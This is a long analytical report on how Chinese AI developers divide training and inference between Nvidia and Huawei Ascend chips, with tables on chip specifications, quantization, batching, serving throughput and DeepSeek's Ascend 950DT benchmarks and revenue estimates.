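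In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that a cluster of 1,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips had been used to post-train all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek's V4 model. A team led by Huawei did this work, not DeepSeek (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Anyone with enough hardware can train a model further once its weights are public.

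DeepSeek has been less open about V4 than about its earlier work. It said it used 2,048 H800 chips for V3. Unemployment Labs lists no such disclosure for V4, and DeepSeek did not respond when Reuters asked about the official's statement. The only Ascend-related material it has published is software.

The accounts therefore conflict less than they appear to. DeepSeek very probably pre-trained V4 on Blackwells, and Huawei's team later showed that Ascends could post-train it. It is unclear whether DeepSeek itself used any Ascends to train V4. It is also unclear where the Blackwells were. In Inner Mongolia they would have needed a US licence, which nobody has reported, but DeepSeek could lawfully have rented them in Malaysia at the time.

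### Company by company

The table brings these reports together. A dash marks work for which the evidence is too thin to name a chip.

| Company | Largest pre-training runs | Smaller models and post-training | Inference | Firmness and date of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Nvidia H800 for V3; very probably Blackwell for V4 | Huawei chips for some smaller models | Ascend for V4.1 Flash | V3 and inference: company (2024 and December 2026). V4: unnamed US official (February 2026) and analysis of weights (November 2026). Smaller models: anonymous sources (2025) |
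| Alibaba | Nvidia, some of it in Southeast Asia; T-Head for the next Qwen, to an unknown extent | Its own chips | Chinese chips on Bailian | Next Qwen and inference: named chief executive (November 2026). The rest: anonymous sources (2025) and press reports (2026) |
| Baidu | Nvidia, as of 2025 | Kunlun P800, on trial for new Ernie versions | — | Anonymous sources (September 2025) |
| Tencent | Nvidia Hopper | — | Probably Huawei | Training: analysis of weights (November 2026). Supplier: anonymous source (December 2026) |
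| ByteDance | Nvidia in Southeast Asia | Chinese chips for Seed-OSS | Chinese chips from several makers | Seed-OSS: named executive (December 2026). The rest: press reports and anonymous sources (2026) |
| Moonshot AI | Nvidia H800 for Kimi K2 and K2.5; very probably Blackwell for K3 | — | — | K2 and K2.5: company. K3: analysis of weights (November 2026) |
| Z.AI | Nvidia Hopper | Chinese chips for GLM-Image, an image generator | — | Training: analysis of weights (November 2026). GLM-Image: press report (June 2026) |
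| Meituan | Chinese chips for LongCat-2.0 | — | — | Company statement, consistent with analysis of weights (2026) |

Chinese companies mostly train their largest models on Nvidia chips and run them for users on Chinese chips. Meituan is the clearest exception, and Alibaba may become another. People often describe the division as domestic chips for training and older Nvidia chips for inference. The part about training is fairly accurate for smaller models, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, ByteDance and Z.AI have all reportedly trained some of these on Chinese chips.

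Inference is harder to check than training because companies rarely disclose which chips they use to serve users. China has a large stock of H20s, which are well suited to inference, so older Nvidia chips probably handle much of it. Companies have also used older Nvidia chips for a lot of the hardest training. DeepSeek used H800s to train V3, and Moonshot used them to train Kimi K2 and K2.5. The latest readable models from Alibaba, Z.AI and Tencent are also consistent with training on Hopper-generation chips.

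Between 2025 and late 2026, older Nvidia chips lost work to both newer Nvidia chips and Chinese ones. Four developers moved from Hopper to Blackwell for new models, while Chinese chips took on more of the serving. Chinese chip companies had 41% of China's AI server market in 2025 and Nvidia had 55%, according to IDC figures quoted by eWeek. Chinese chips have also begun to take on larger training jobs. Reports from 2025 described small models and trials, but by November 2026 Alibaba was using its own chips for its next main model, and DeepSeek reportedly planned to train V5 on Huawei's Ascend 950 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*).

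The November rule could move some of the hardest work back to older Nvidia chips. If a company loses its rented Blackwells, the Hoppers it already owns may again be its best chips for training.

### How an operator decides

Companies do not publish the rules by which they assign work, but their choices fit a simple one: give each job to the least scarce chip that can do it. This is tiered substitution, and an example shows why it pays. Suppose a company has 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300s and 8,000 recent Ascends. By Cunningham's estimates, about four Ascends match one GB300 at inference, while frontier training takes eight to ten (nine in this example). The company can divide the work in two ways:

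| Arrangement | Training capacity, in GB300s | Inference capacity, in GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia trains, Ascend serves | 1,000 | 8,000 ÷ 4 = 2,000 |
| Ascend trains, Nvidia serves | 8,000 ÷ 9 ≈ 890 | 1,000 |

Using Nvidia chips for training gives the company twice as much inference and slightly more training from the same hardware. If it then needs more training than its GB300s can provide, it can start by moving the jobs least affected by weaker chips, such as training small models or generating answers for reinforcement learning.

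Scarcity is only part of the cost. A fuller version of the comparison would be:

cost of a job on a chip = (chip-hours × value of each hour in its best other use) + (chance of failure × cost of failure) + engineering cost

Large training runs differ from other work mainly in how much a failure wastes. Unemployment Labs estimates that training V4-Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months, or roughly 3 to 5 million chip-hours. The B300, a Blackwell chip, rented for $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, according to The Business Times. At that price, a run that failed at the very end would waste about $20 million to $40 million. The lost time may matter more. Moonshot releases a major model about every six months, so losing three months would take up half a cycle. DeepSeek reportedly had such a failure when it tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips.

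A chip failure disrupts serving much less than training, because the other copies of the model keep running. A company can also try new chips on a small part of its traffic and add more as they prove reliable. Chips for a frontier training run are hard to test this way, because some failures appear only when thousands of chips work together.

The engineering work needed to move to domestic chips is also more worthwhile for inference than for training. Programmers have to rewrite and tune code written for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, before it runs well on CANN, Huawei's equivalent. For inference, they can do this once per model and use the result on tens of thousands of chips. Researchers preparing a new model change their training code much more often, so the same effort brings less benefit. The effort is easier to justify for a company that designs its own chips, as Alibaba and Baidu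 do, or that works closely with a chipmaker. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes DeepSeek and Huawei as partners of this kind. DeepSeek cannot buy the computing it needs, and Huawei has no leading AI developer of its own to prove its chips on. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to run mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028.

Official pressure makes Chinese chips more attractive than their performance alone would. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reports that ByteDance gave them a larger share of its 2026 budget, partly to reduce geopolitical risk and partly because Beijing had called for it. A company can comply without risking its main model by buying Chinese chips for inference. This pressure therefore affects what companies buy more than which chips they use to train their best models.

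By renting abroad, Chinese companies could keep their hardest work on Nvidia's newest chips whatever Beijing asked them to buy at home. Washington has now put that supply in doubt, which makes time on a Blackwell more valuable. AsiaOne reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are already moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips. Jobs that barely justified using a Blackwell a few months ago should be the next to move.

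## How can older Nvidia chips serve current models?

Older Nvidia chips can serve even very large current models if operators reduce how much data the chips must store and tune the software to them. Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, runs DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on H20s. *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), a post by its engineers on the blog of the research group LMSYS, describes the methods and reports that a server of eight H20s generated up to 271 tokens per second for a single user. It compares this with 384 reported for the B300, a Blackwell chip that does arithmetic about 46 times as fast in the number formats used. Serving one user at a time is the best case for the H20, because generation speed then depends mostly on memory bandwidth, and the B300 has only 1.67 times as much.

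### What the chips offer and what they lack

The table covers the versions made for large servers, with speeds in trillions of dense operations per second. The A100 figures come from NVIDIA's *a100 datasheet* and the A800 figures from Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*. The H800 and H20 figures come from *Together with SGLang* by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who used them to plan Ant Group's earlier H20 service.

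| | A100 | A800 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Ampere | Ampere | Hopper | Hopper |
| Memory | 80 GB | 80 GB | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.0 TB/s | 2.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| 16-bit speed | 312 | 312 | 989 | 148 |
| 8-bit speed | 624, integers only | 624, integers only | 1,979 | 296 |
| Links within a server | 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| 4-bit floating point | No | No | No | No |

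Memory size and bandwidth vary between versions of the same chip. The A100 also came with 40 GB of memory, and Lenovo Press lists a plug-in card version of the H800 with a memory bandwidth of only 2 TB/s. Ant Group uses H20s with 141 GB of memory for decode.

All four chips run CUDA, so operators can use mature serving software such as SGLang, which supported DeepSeek V4 on the day of the model's release, according to LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026). Number formats are a harder problem. An 8-bit integer format spaces its 256 values evenly, while an 8-bit floating-point format (FP8) places its values closer together near zero, which suits a model whose numbers are mostly small with a few large ones. DeepSeek released R1 in FP8, which Ampere chips cannot multiply directly. V4 stores its experts in 4-bit floating point (FP4), which neither Ampere nor Hopper chips can multiply directly.

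One workaround is to keep the weights in the small format and expand each one just before multiplying it, which saves memory and time spent reading the weights but doesn't reduce the arithmetic. Another is to convert the model once to integers that the chip handles directly.

### Storing weights in fewer bits

Storing a model's weights at lower precision takes less memory, so the model can run on fewer chips. SGLang's documentation page *DeepSeek R1* recommends 32 A100s to run R1 with 16-bit weights, 16 with 8-bit integers and 8 with 4-bit integers. An operator with 32 A100s can therefore run two 8-bit copies instead of one 16-bit copy. In one published test, this raised total output by a third without lowering scores on two standard benchmarks.

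Running each copy of a model on fewer chips also reduces the data that chips have to exchange. A 70-billion-parameter model needs two A100s at 16 bits, but at 4 bits its weights take up 35 GB and fit on one. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) notes that removing the traffic between the two chips can speed up serving more than the smaller weights do.

The loss of quality is usually small. The same paper cites more than 500,000 evaluations of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, in which FP8 caused no measurable loss and 8-bit integers caused a loss of 1% to 3%. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) found that 8-bit versions of mid-size models stayed within 0.77 points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The 4-bit versions lost up to 1.4 points on MMLU and about 4 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All of these models are smaller than the largest Chinese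 ones.

How much 4-bit weights speed up serving depends on how many users share the chip. *Twice as Fast* reports that they made serving 1.35 to 2.12 times as fast for one user but no faster for a batch of 256, although the second result comes from a single model. The gain disappears because an A100, by its specifications, spends longer reading 16-bit weights than calculating only until about 153 users share it. Reading 4-bit weights takes a quarter of the time, so calculating becomes the slower step at about 38 users. Above 153 users, the chip runs at the same speed with either kind of weights, because it still does the arithmetic in 16 bits.

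Ant Group stores V4-Pro's experts in 4 bits and multiplies them in FP8. Compared with 8-bit storage, this left 1.7 times as much memory for users' context on a group of 32 H20s and 4.5 times as much on a group of 16, where the weights take up more of each chip's memory. The converted model solved 95.5% of 1,000 GSM8K problems, just above the company's threshold of 95%. But the engineers did not publish a comparable score for the unconverted model, and GSM8K is easy enough for current models that the test might not reveal a loss of accuracy on harder work.

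### Models that read and store less

Mixture-of-experts models reduce arithmetic at any batch size, but they save reading time only when few users share the chips. Liu gives a formula for the share of experts that a batch uses, assuming that tokens spread evenly across them:

share of experts read = 1 − (1 − experts per token ÷ total experts)^(users in the batch)

When a model uses 8 of its 256 experts for each token, one user needs 3% of the experts, 8 users need 22% and 64 users need 87%. The chips also have to store every expert, so these models need a lot of memory relative to the computation they do. In practice, some experts are used more than others, and the chips that hold them delay the rest. Ant Group raised output per chip by 13.5% by copying and rearranging the busiest experts.

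Newer forms of attention shrink the other large use of memory, the KV cache. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores a compressed version of each token's keys and values. In Liu's example, based on DeepSeek-V3.2, the cache takes about 70 kilobytes per token. That is less than half of what Llama 3 70B needs even with an 8-bit cache, though DeepSeek's model is almost ten times as large. The compressed cache is harder to divide between chips. Of Liu's two layouts, the one that leaves more room for the cache lowers the theoretical maximum speed for a single user from about 205 tokens per second to 85.

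Sparse attention reads only the earlier tokens that seem most relevant. Liu calculates that it cuts the time spent reading caches from 9.2 to 2.3 milliseconds per token for 64 users. It doesn't free memory for more users, because the chips have to keep the whole conversation in case a later token depends on any part of it. It also adds a step that scores the earlier tokens, which takes more computation as the conversation grows.

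Developers build both kinds of attention into the model, so an operator cannot simply switch them on. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) attributes them partly to China's shortage of chips. That is plausible, but a smaller cache also saves money when a model runs on new chips. Operators can still improve how the software stores the cache. One such change let Ant Group's V4-Pro service hold 2.27 times as much context, with no loss of speed in its tests.

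### Larger batches and drafted tokens

Batching costs no quality, but each user waits longer for each token. Ant Group sells three levels of service on its H20s, and Zhang and colleagues give the settings for DeepSeek-R1:

| Service level | Time allowed per token | Users per chip | Output tokens per second, per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 70 ms | 48 | 714 |
| Pro | 50 ms | 32 | 675 |
| Max | 30 ms | 12 | 423 |

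The fastest service needs about 70% more chips than the slowest to produce the same output. Going from 32 to 48 users raises output by only 6%, which suggests that the H20 is nearing the limit of its computing power.

Operators can also have a small model draft the next few tokens, which the main model checks in one pass. When the guesses are right, the chips produce several tokens for each reading of the weights. On 16 H20s with an 8,000-token prompt, a tuned version of this method raised V4-Pro's speed for one user from 38 to 172 tokens per second. Wrong guesses waste arithmetic, so drafting helps less in large batches. With R1, longer drafts raised a single user's speed from 43 to 52 tokens per second but cut a chip's output at 32 users from 675 to 554.

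Reading long prompts remains slow on the H20 even after tuning. V4-Pro took 44 seconds to read a million-token prompt on 32 of them.

### How many chips does a 300 GB model need?

Four chips with 80 GB each have 320 GB of memory, enough to hold a 300 GB model. But the serving software also needs working memory. If it takes 5 GB per chip, nothing is left for the users' KV caches, and the four chips can load the model but serve nobody. More generally:

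users = (75 GB × number of chips − 300 GB) ÷ cache per user

Llama 3 70B's cache takes 160 kilobytes per token in 8-bit form, so an 8,000-token conversation needs 1.28 GB and a 32,000-token one needs 5.12 GB. A 16-bit cache would double these amounts and halve the number of users the chips could serve.

| Chips | Memory left for caches | Users with 8,000 tokens each | Users with 32,000 tokens each |
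|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 GB | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 75 GB | 58 | 14 |
| 8 | 300 GB | 234 | 58 |
| 16 | 900 GB | 703 | 175 |

Doubling the chips from 8 to 16 triples the number of users they can serve at once, because the group still stores only one copy of the weights. Serving 1,000 users at once, with 8,000 tokens each, takes 22 chips. The techniques above raise the eight-chip limit of 234 users. Halving the weights to 150 GB raises it to 351, and shrinking the cache to 70 kilobytes per token instead raises it to 535. These figures assume that the weights and caches are divided evenly among the chips, which some layouts do not allow.

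Answers must also arrive at a tolerable speed. To generate one token for each of 234 users, eight A100s would have to read 300 GB of weights and 300 GB of caches. At a combined 16.3 TB/s, that takes about 37 milliseconds, so each user gets at most 27 tokens per second. This assumes a mixture-of-experts model, for which arithmetic is not the limit. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer takes 37 seconds, and the eight chips can finish about six answers per second, or roughly half a million a day if requests arrive evenly.

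Ant Group faced the same choice with V4-Pro. One server of eight H20s could hold the model and a single million-token conversation. Two servers could hold four such conversations, but with only one user, speed fell from 183 to 150 tokens per second.

### The chips in use

Most of the older Nvidia chips in China are H20s. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia made about a million H20s in 2024 and that Chinese buyers took almost all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*. This fits ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.5 million sold by April 2025. A100s and A800s, which lack FP8 support, make up only about a sixth of the older Nvidia chips that Chinese customers bought legally, by ChinaTalk's figures. Individual companies own a mixture of chips. DeepSeek, for example, has 30,000 H20s, 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, according to Tom's Hardware.

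There is good evidence that H20s are used to serve users. Zhang and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that Ant Group ran H20 clusters "at very large scale", and in August 2026 its engineers described the chips as still widely deployed. The weights of a recent Ant Group model contain traces of Blackwell, so the company seems to train on newer chips than it uses for serving.

There is much less evidence that companies moved chips from training to serving. The H20 was always better suited to inference, so its use there does not show that anyone moved it from training. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and also served V3 and R1 on H800s, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), but that does not show that the same machines were used for both. Moving older chips to serving would make sense for a company that now trains on Blackwells, but no Chinese operator appears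 to have documented doing so.

Support for the oldest chips may also be weakening. Independent developers have converted a DeepSeek model to run on the A100 and A800, but it needs a patched version of SGLang.

### Ageing and running costs

The first A100s are now six years old. Chinese operators have published little about how often such chips fail, though they plan for failures. Ant Group spread each copy of R1 over 16 H20s for decode, partly so that a fault would affect fewer users. DeepSeek used groups of 144 H800s. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a group of 16 would have a failure about every 114 days and a group of 144 about every 13 days. Replacements are also hard to get. Lenovo withdrew its A800s in October 2023, and Nvidia has stopped making the H20.

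Newer chips produce far more tokens per processor. For DeepSeek's V3 and R1, Ant Group got up to 714 output tokens per second from each H20, and DeepSeek averaged 1,850 from each H800. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 from a server of eight H100s, or about 2,800 each. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports about 13,400 from each Blackwell processor. These figures are only roughly comparable because the tests used different prompt lengths and settings.

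Even so, an old chip that a company has already paid for can be worth keeping for a long time. Replacing it with a new Chinese chip saves money only if:

old chips replaced × hourly running cost of each > hourly purchase cost of the new chip + its hourly running cost

The A800 draws up to 500 watts, which costs 5 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a new Chinese chip cost $15,000, lasted five years and drew 1 kilowatt, it would cost about 44 cents an hour to buy and run. It would have to do the work of nine A800s to pay for itself through electricity savings alone. If cooling, space and repairs doubled the running cost of both chips, it would have to replace five or six. These prices are illustrative, and the real threshold depends on contracts and repair records that companies keep private.

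A data centre that has run out of power or space has reason to replace old chips sooner, because faster chips could use the same capacity. If a company has power and space to spare but cannot buy as many new chips as it wants, it will probably keep its old chips running alongside the new ones.

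## How well do Chinese chips serve models?

Huawei's newest chips serve large models fast enough for a commercial service, but it takes about three of them to match one Nvidia Blackwell chip. The strongest evidence is measurements that DeepSeek published in December 2026. Huawei's previous generation is weaker, so the company joined hundreds of those chips into one machine to compensate.

### CloudMatrix384

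CloudMatrix384 is a superpod of 384 Ascend 910C chips and 192 general-purpose processors. In an ordinary cluster, chips exchange data quickly within a server and much more slowly between servers. Here every chip has a fast link to all the others, so an operator can spread one model over hundreds of them. Tan (2025), in *Optimizing inference engine for large MoE language models*, a talk by a Huawei laboratory director, compared it with NVL72, Nvidia's system of 72 linked Blackwell chips:

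| | NVL72 | CloudMatrix384 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 |
| Peak arithmetic, in quadrillions of operations per second | 180 | 300 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 576 TB/s | 1,229 TB/s |
| Total bandwidth of the links between chips | 130 TB/s | 269 TB/s |

A single 910C has less than a third of the Blackwell chip's arithmetic speed and 40% of its memory bandwidth. Huawei's machine has more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's, so its total is higher on every measure, but it uses more electricity. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 910Cs draw 23 megawatts, or about 550 kilowatts for each superpod.

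*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, a 2025 paper by staff of Huawei and the AI company SiliconFlow, describes how the machine runs DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. The software divides the hardware into a pool of chips for prefill, a pool of chips for decode, and a shared pool of memory that holds the KV caches. Any chip can read from the shared memory at the same speed, so a request can go to any free chip. In many other systems, a request has to go to a chip near its KV cache, even if that chip is busy.

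For decode, the operator spreads the model's experts across many dies (pieces of silicon, two to a 910C). R1 has 256 experts in each layer, and the paper's largest arrangement uses 320 dies with one expert on each. The extra dies leave room for second copies of heavily used experts. Each die then reads the weights of only one expert and applies them to tokens from many users. This adds delay, because every token has to travel to the dies that hold its experts and back in every layer. The fast links keep this delay small, and the software hides part of it by alternating between two half-batches, so that the dies can calculate on one while sending data for the other.

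Like the A100, the 910C cannot multiply FP8 numbers directly, so the engineers converted R1 to 8-bit integers. In their tests on 16 benchmarks, the converted model's accuracy was close to that of DeepSeek's own service.

| Work | Limit on time per token | Tokens per second, per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 4,000-token prompts | – | 6,688 |
| Decode | 50 ms | 1,943 |
| Decode | 15 ms | 538 |

At the 50-millisecond limit, each user gets at least 20 tokens per second and a chip serves about 97 users. At 15 milliseconds, each user gets at least 67 tokens per second, but a chip serves only about 8 users. The faster service needs 3.6 times as many chips to produce the same total number of tokens.

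Per chip, the 910C's decode result is slightly better than the 1,850 tokens per second that DeepSeek averaged from its H800s. It is nearly three times the 675 that Ant Group got from each H20 with the same model and the same 50-millisecond limit. The H20 reads memory faster than the 910C, so the H20's weaker arithmetic probably explains the gap at these batch sizes.

The paper's main claim is that the 910C is more efficient than published results show for the H100 and H800. It divides each chip's output by its peak arithmetic speed, which gives the 910C 1.29 tokens per second for every trillion operations per second. The lead over the H800 is clear, but the lead over the H100 depends on the test. LMSYS got about 2,800 tokens per second from each H100 under different settings, which comes to 1.4 by the same measure. Huawei's staff also tested the 910C under controlled conditions, while DeepSeek's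 H800 figure is an average from a live service with uneven traffic. The paper is good evidence that the design works, but its comparisons with Nvidia chips are the vendor's own.

### DeepSeek's benchmarks on the Ascend 950DT

The next generation, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions that share a processor. The prefill version, the 950PR, has cheaper memory, according to 快科技's *Kimi K3也为国产AI芯片优化* (2026). The 950DT has 144 GB of memory with 4 TB/s of bandwidth, which suits it to decode and training.

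The Ascend code that DeepSeek released on 1 December is part of DeepInfer, its serving software, which first came out in October 2026. V4.1 Flash, the model it runs on the 950DT, needs little compute and memory for its size. 腾讯科技's *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账* reports that the model has 552 billion parameters but uses about 8 billion for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. Its main KV cache takes about 890 bytes per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs less than 100 MB.

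DeepSeek's code repository includes charts that compare the 950DT with Nvidia's B200 under the same settings. Each copy of the model ran on 64 chips, with contexts of 130,000 tokens and a small model drafting three tokens at a time. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* reads the decode results off the charts, so they are approximate. The speeds per user were calculated by dividing these results.

| Users per chip | 950DT, tokens per second | B200, tokens per second | 950DT as share of B200 | Speed per user, 950DT | Speed per user, B200 |
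|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% | 338 | 363 |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 84% | 294 | 350 |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% | 213 | 328 |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% | 131 | 280 |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% | 71 | 186 |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% | 39 | 108 |

At the same speed per user, one B200 can serve three or four times as many users as one Ascend 950DT, which is close to the ratio Cunningham had modelled for the GB300. At about 330 tokens per second each, the B200 can serve 32 users and the 950DT 8. At about 130, the B200 can serve roughly 200, estimated from the neighbouring rows in the article, and the 950DT 64. Equal speed is the useful basis for comparison because an operator usually promises a certain speed and then fits in as many users as it can. The article concludes that the Ascend nearly matches the B200 under light load and falls behind as users are added.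 That is true row by row, but it understates the B200's advantage because the B200's users get faster answers in every row.

In prefill, the Ascend 950DT processed 29,900 to 31,900 tokens per second, about 37% of the B200's speed of 79,500 to 87,500. This is better than the specifications suggest, since the article lists the 950DT at 804 trillion 8-bit operations per second, 18% of the B200's 4,500 trillion.

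By a rough calculation, the difference arises because the B200 uses a smaller share of its peak arithmetic speed on this model. The model has 8 billion active parameters, so it needs about 16 billion operations to read a token. At its best prefill speed, the 950DT therefore does about 510 trillion operations per second, or 63% of its 8-bit peak. The B200 does about 1,400 trillion, or 31%. These estimates leave out attention, and both chips do some of the work in 4-bit numbers, for which their peaks are higher. A model with more active parameters might use more of the B200's capacity.

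The Ascend figures may not apply to every 950DT either. Huawei's specification for a superpod of 8,192 chips implies that each chip performs nearly 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, not 804 trillion. The difference could come from how Huawei sorts its 950 chips. Shan and Patel found that only some of the chips meet the full design, so Huawei sorts them into many versions with different numbers of working cores and different memory.

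DeepSeek's results are more convincing than a chipmaker's because it uses the chips it measures. But it is also Huawei's close partner, and it wrote the software used on both chips in the comparison. Still, the benchmarks use the same model and settings on both chips, and outsiders can repeat them because the released code runs on both.

### The live service

DeepSeek also published figures from two hours of real traffic on the afternoon of 1 December. Requests averaged 98,440 tokens of input. According to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, half got their first token within 277 milliseconds and 90% within 459 milliseconds. The answers then arrived at 138 tokens per second.

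DeepSeek's service handled a 98,000-token prompt in 277 milliseconds because it had already processed 97.2% of the input and stored the results, as 大G看科技 (2026) notes in *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通*. No chip in this comparison could read that many new tokens so quickly. Agents and chatbots resend the whole conversation at every turn, so most of each request is a repeat. Only about 2,800 tokens were new here, and a 950DT reading 26,000 tokens per second can process those in about a tenth of a second. Without the stored results, one chip would need nearly four seconds to read the same prompt.

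In October, DeepSeek described a storage system of about 100 pebibytes (roughly 110 million gigabytes) that keeps caches for three days for agents and seven for chatbots, according to 卜 in *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架*. DeepSeek runs prefill on ordinary eight-chip servers and decode on groups of 64 to 128 linked chips, and it shifts capacity between the two as traffic changes.

DeepSeek summarized its comparison with Nvidia as estimated revenue. At 80% load, an Ascend 950DT would have earned 117.9 yuan ($17.60) an hour, 37% of the 318.1 yuan for an unnamed rival chip. The rival is almost certainly a B200 or GB200, because those are the Nvidia chips that DeepInfer supports. DeepSeek calculated the revenue by multiplying the number of tokens by its off-peak list price, although the two hours fell in its peak period. Peak prices would have doubled both figures and left the ratio unchanged.

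The 37% ratio has weaknesses too. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026) reports that the rival's figures came from published benchmark data, not from the same live traffic. 大G看科技 adds that DeepSeek assumed the 80% load and did not measure it. In October DeepSeek had put its live revenue at $38 per chip-hour, on hardware it did not fully disclose. The Ascend earns 46% of that figure, though DeepSeek's prices and software may have changed in between. The benchmarks suggest a ratio of about a third, so 37% is plausible.

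DeepSeek described the Ascend traffic as large-scale but did not say what share of its total traffic this was, so the description does not show that DeepSeek could run inference without Nvidia chips. Other companies cannot get the same results from the released code alone, because it leaves out the cache storage, the system that coordinates prefill with decode, and some of the load balancing.

A simpler option for smaller operators is to run DeepSeek V4 Flash on a single server. The guide *DeepSeek V4 Flash* from vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, shows that an 8-bit version of the model fits on eight older Ascend chips with 64 GB each. However, the field study *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) reports that vLLM has only some of the features on Ascend that it has on Nvidia chips.

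### Could 16,000 Ascends carry DeepSeek's traffic?

The 16,000 Huawei accelerators that Liang Wenfeng mentioned in the leaked transcript were reportedly DeepSeek's own allocation. Cunningham modelled how much text they could process in a day, counting both what the model reads and what it writes:

| Model served by the whole fleet | Theoretical capacity, tokens per day | Realistic capacity, tokens per day |
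|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | 6.9 trillion | 3.1 to 4.8 trillion |
| V4 Flash | 24 trillion | 11 to 17 trillion |

The realistic figures allow for downtime, uneven demand and the usual gap between modeled and measured performance. Cunningham estimated demand at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day from DeepSeek's prices and estimated revenue, excluding the free chat service. The fleet would cover that whole range if it served only V4 Flash, but if it served only V4 Pro, it would cover the low end and fall well short of the high end.

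The real mix was somewhere in between. Cunningham estimates that V4 Flash handled 70% of DeepSeek's agent traffic. If the same share applied to everything, the fleet's capacity would be:

low estimate: 1 ÷ (0.7 ÷ 11 + 0.3 ÷ 3.1) ≈ 6 trillion tokens per day

high estimate: 1 ÷ (0.7 ÷ 17 + 0.3 ÷ 4.8) ≈ 10 trillion tokens per day

In this mix, V4 Pro processes 30% of the tokens but uses about 60% of the chips' time, so a small shift of users to this larger model could leave DeepSeek short of capacity.

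These estimates date from the summer of 2026, and DeepSeek's traffic has since outgrown them. In October the company said a single cluster was serving 155 trillion tokens of V4.1 Flash a day, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026). On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, DeepSeek's traffic rose from about 1.1 trillion tokens a day in Cunningham's count to about 14 trillion by early December.

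A fleet of 16,000 Ascends could plausibly handle 155 trillion tokens a day, because most of those tokens are cached input, which takes little compute to process. If 2.8% are new input, as in the December snapshot, the chips have to process about 4.3 trillion new input tokens a day. At 26,000 tokens per second each, that takes about 1,900 chips. Output is harder to estimate. *DeepSeek开源推理框架，社媒测算推理毛利率或超95%* quotes an outside analyst who assumed that output makes up 1% of all tokens. That would be 1.55 trillion tokens a day, which would take about 2,100 chips at the benchmark rate for 64 users, or 2,700 if live service reaches 80% of that rate.

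By this estimate, 4,000 to 5,000 950DTs could handle the whole load if it arrived evenly through the day. Busy hours would require more chips, and the number needed would rise quickly if output made up a larger share of the load. Even so, the model and the caching affect capacity far more than the choice between an Ascend and a B200.

DeepSeek also seems to be planning for many more than 16,000 chips. Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports plans for a gigawatt-scale cluster of 950DTs, which would draw more than 40 times the power Cunningham estimated for the existing fleet.

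### Energy and cost per token

In Cunningham's model, the 950DT and the GB300 use about the same energy per token, while the 910C uses about three times as much. A GB300 produces roughly three times as many tokens as a 950DT, so the 950DT must draw about a third of the GB300's power.

| Chip | Energy per token, relative to the GB300 |
|---|---|
| GB300 | 1 |
| Ascend 950DT | about 1 |
| Ascend 910C | about 3 |

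A separate calculation for Kimi K3, reported by 快科技 in July, even put the 950DT ahead of Nvidia's B300 in tokens per watt. It relied on specifications, and Chinese companies had only begun to install the 950DT at the time. Both results are therefore predictions, and the claim that Huawei has caught up on energy efficiency still needs to be tested by measuring power use. The 910C's disadvantage is easier to believe, since Huawei's older machine gets its performance by running very large numbers of chips.

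Electricity is a small part of the cost of serving. The 16,000-chip estimate comes to about 1.4 kilowatts per 910C, including its share of the rest of the superpod. Even if a 950DT used twice as much, its power would cost about 29 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, under 2% of the $17.60 that DeepSeek says it earns. Energy per token matters more where a data centre's power supply is fixed, because a 910C would serve only a third as many tokens with the same power.

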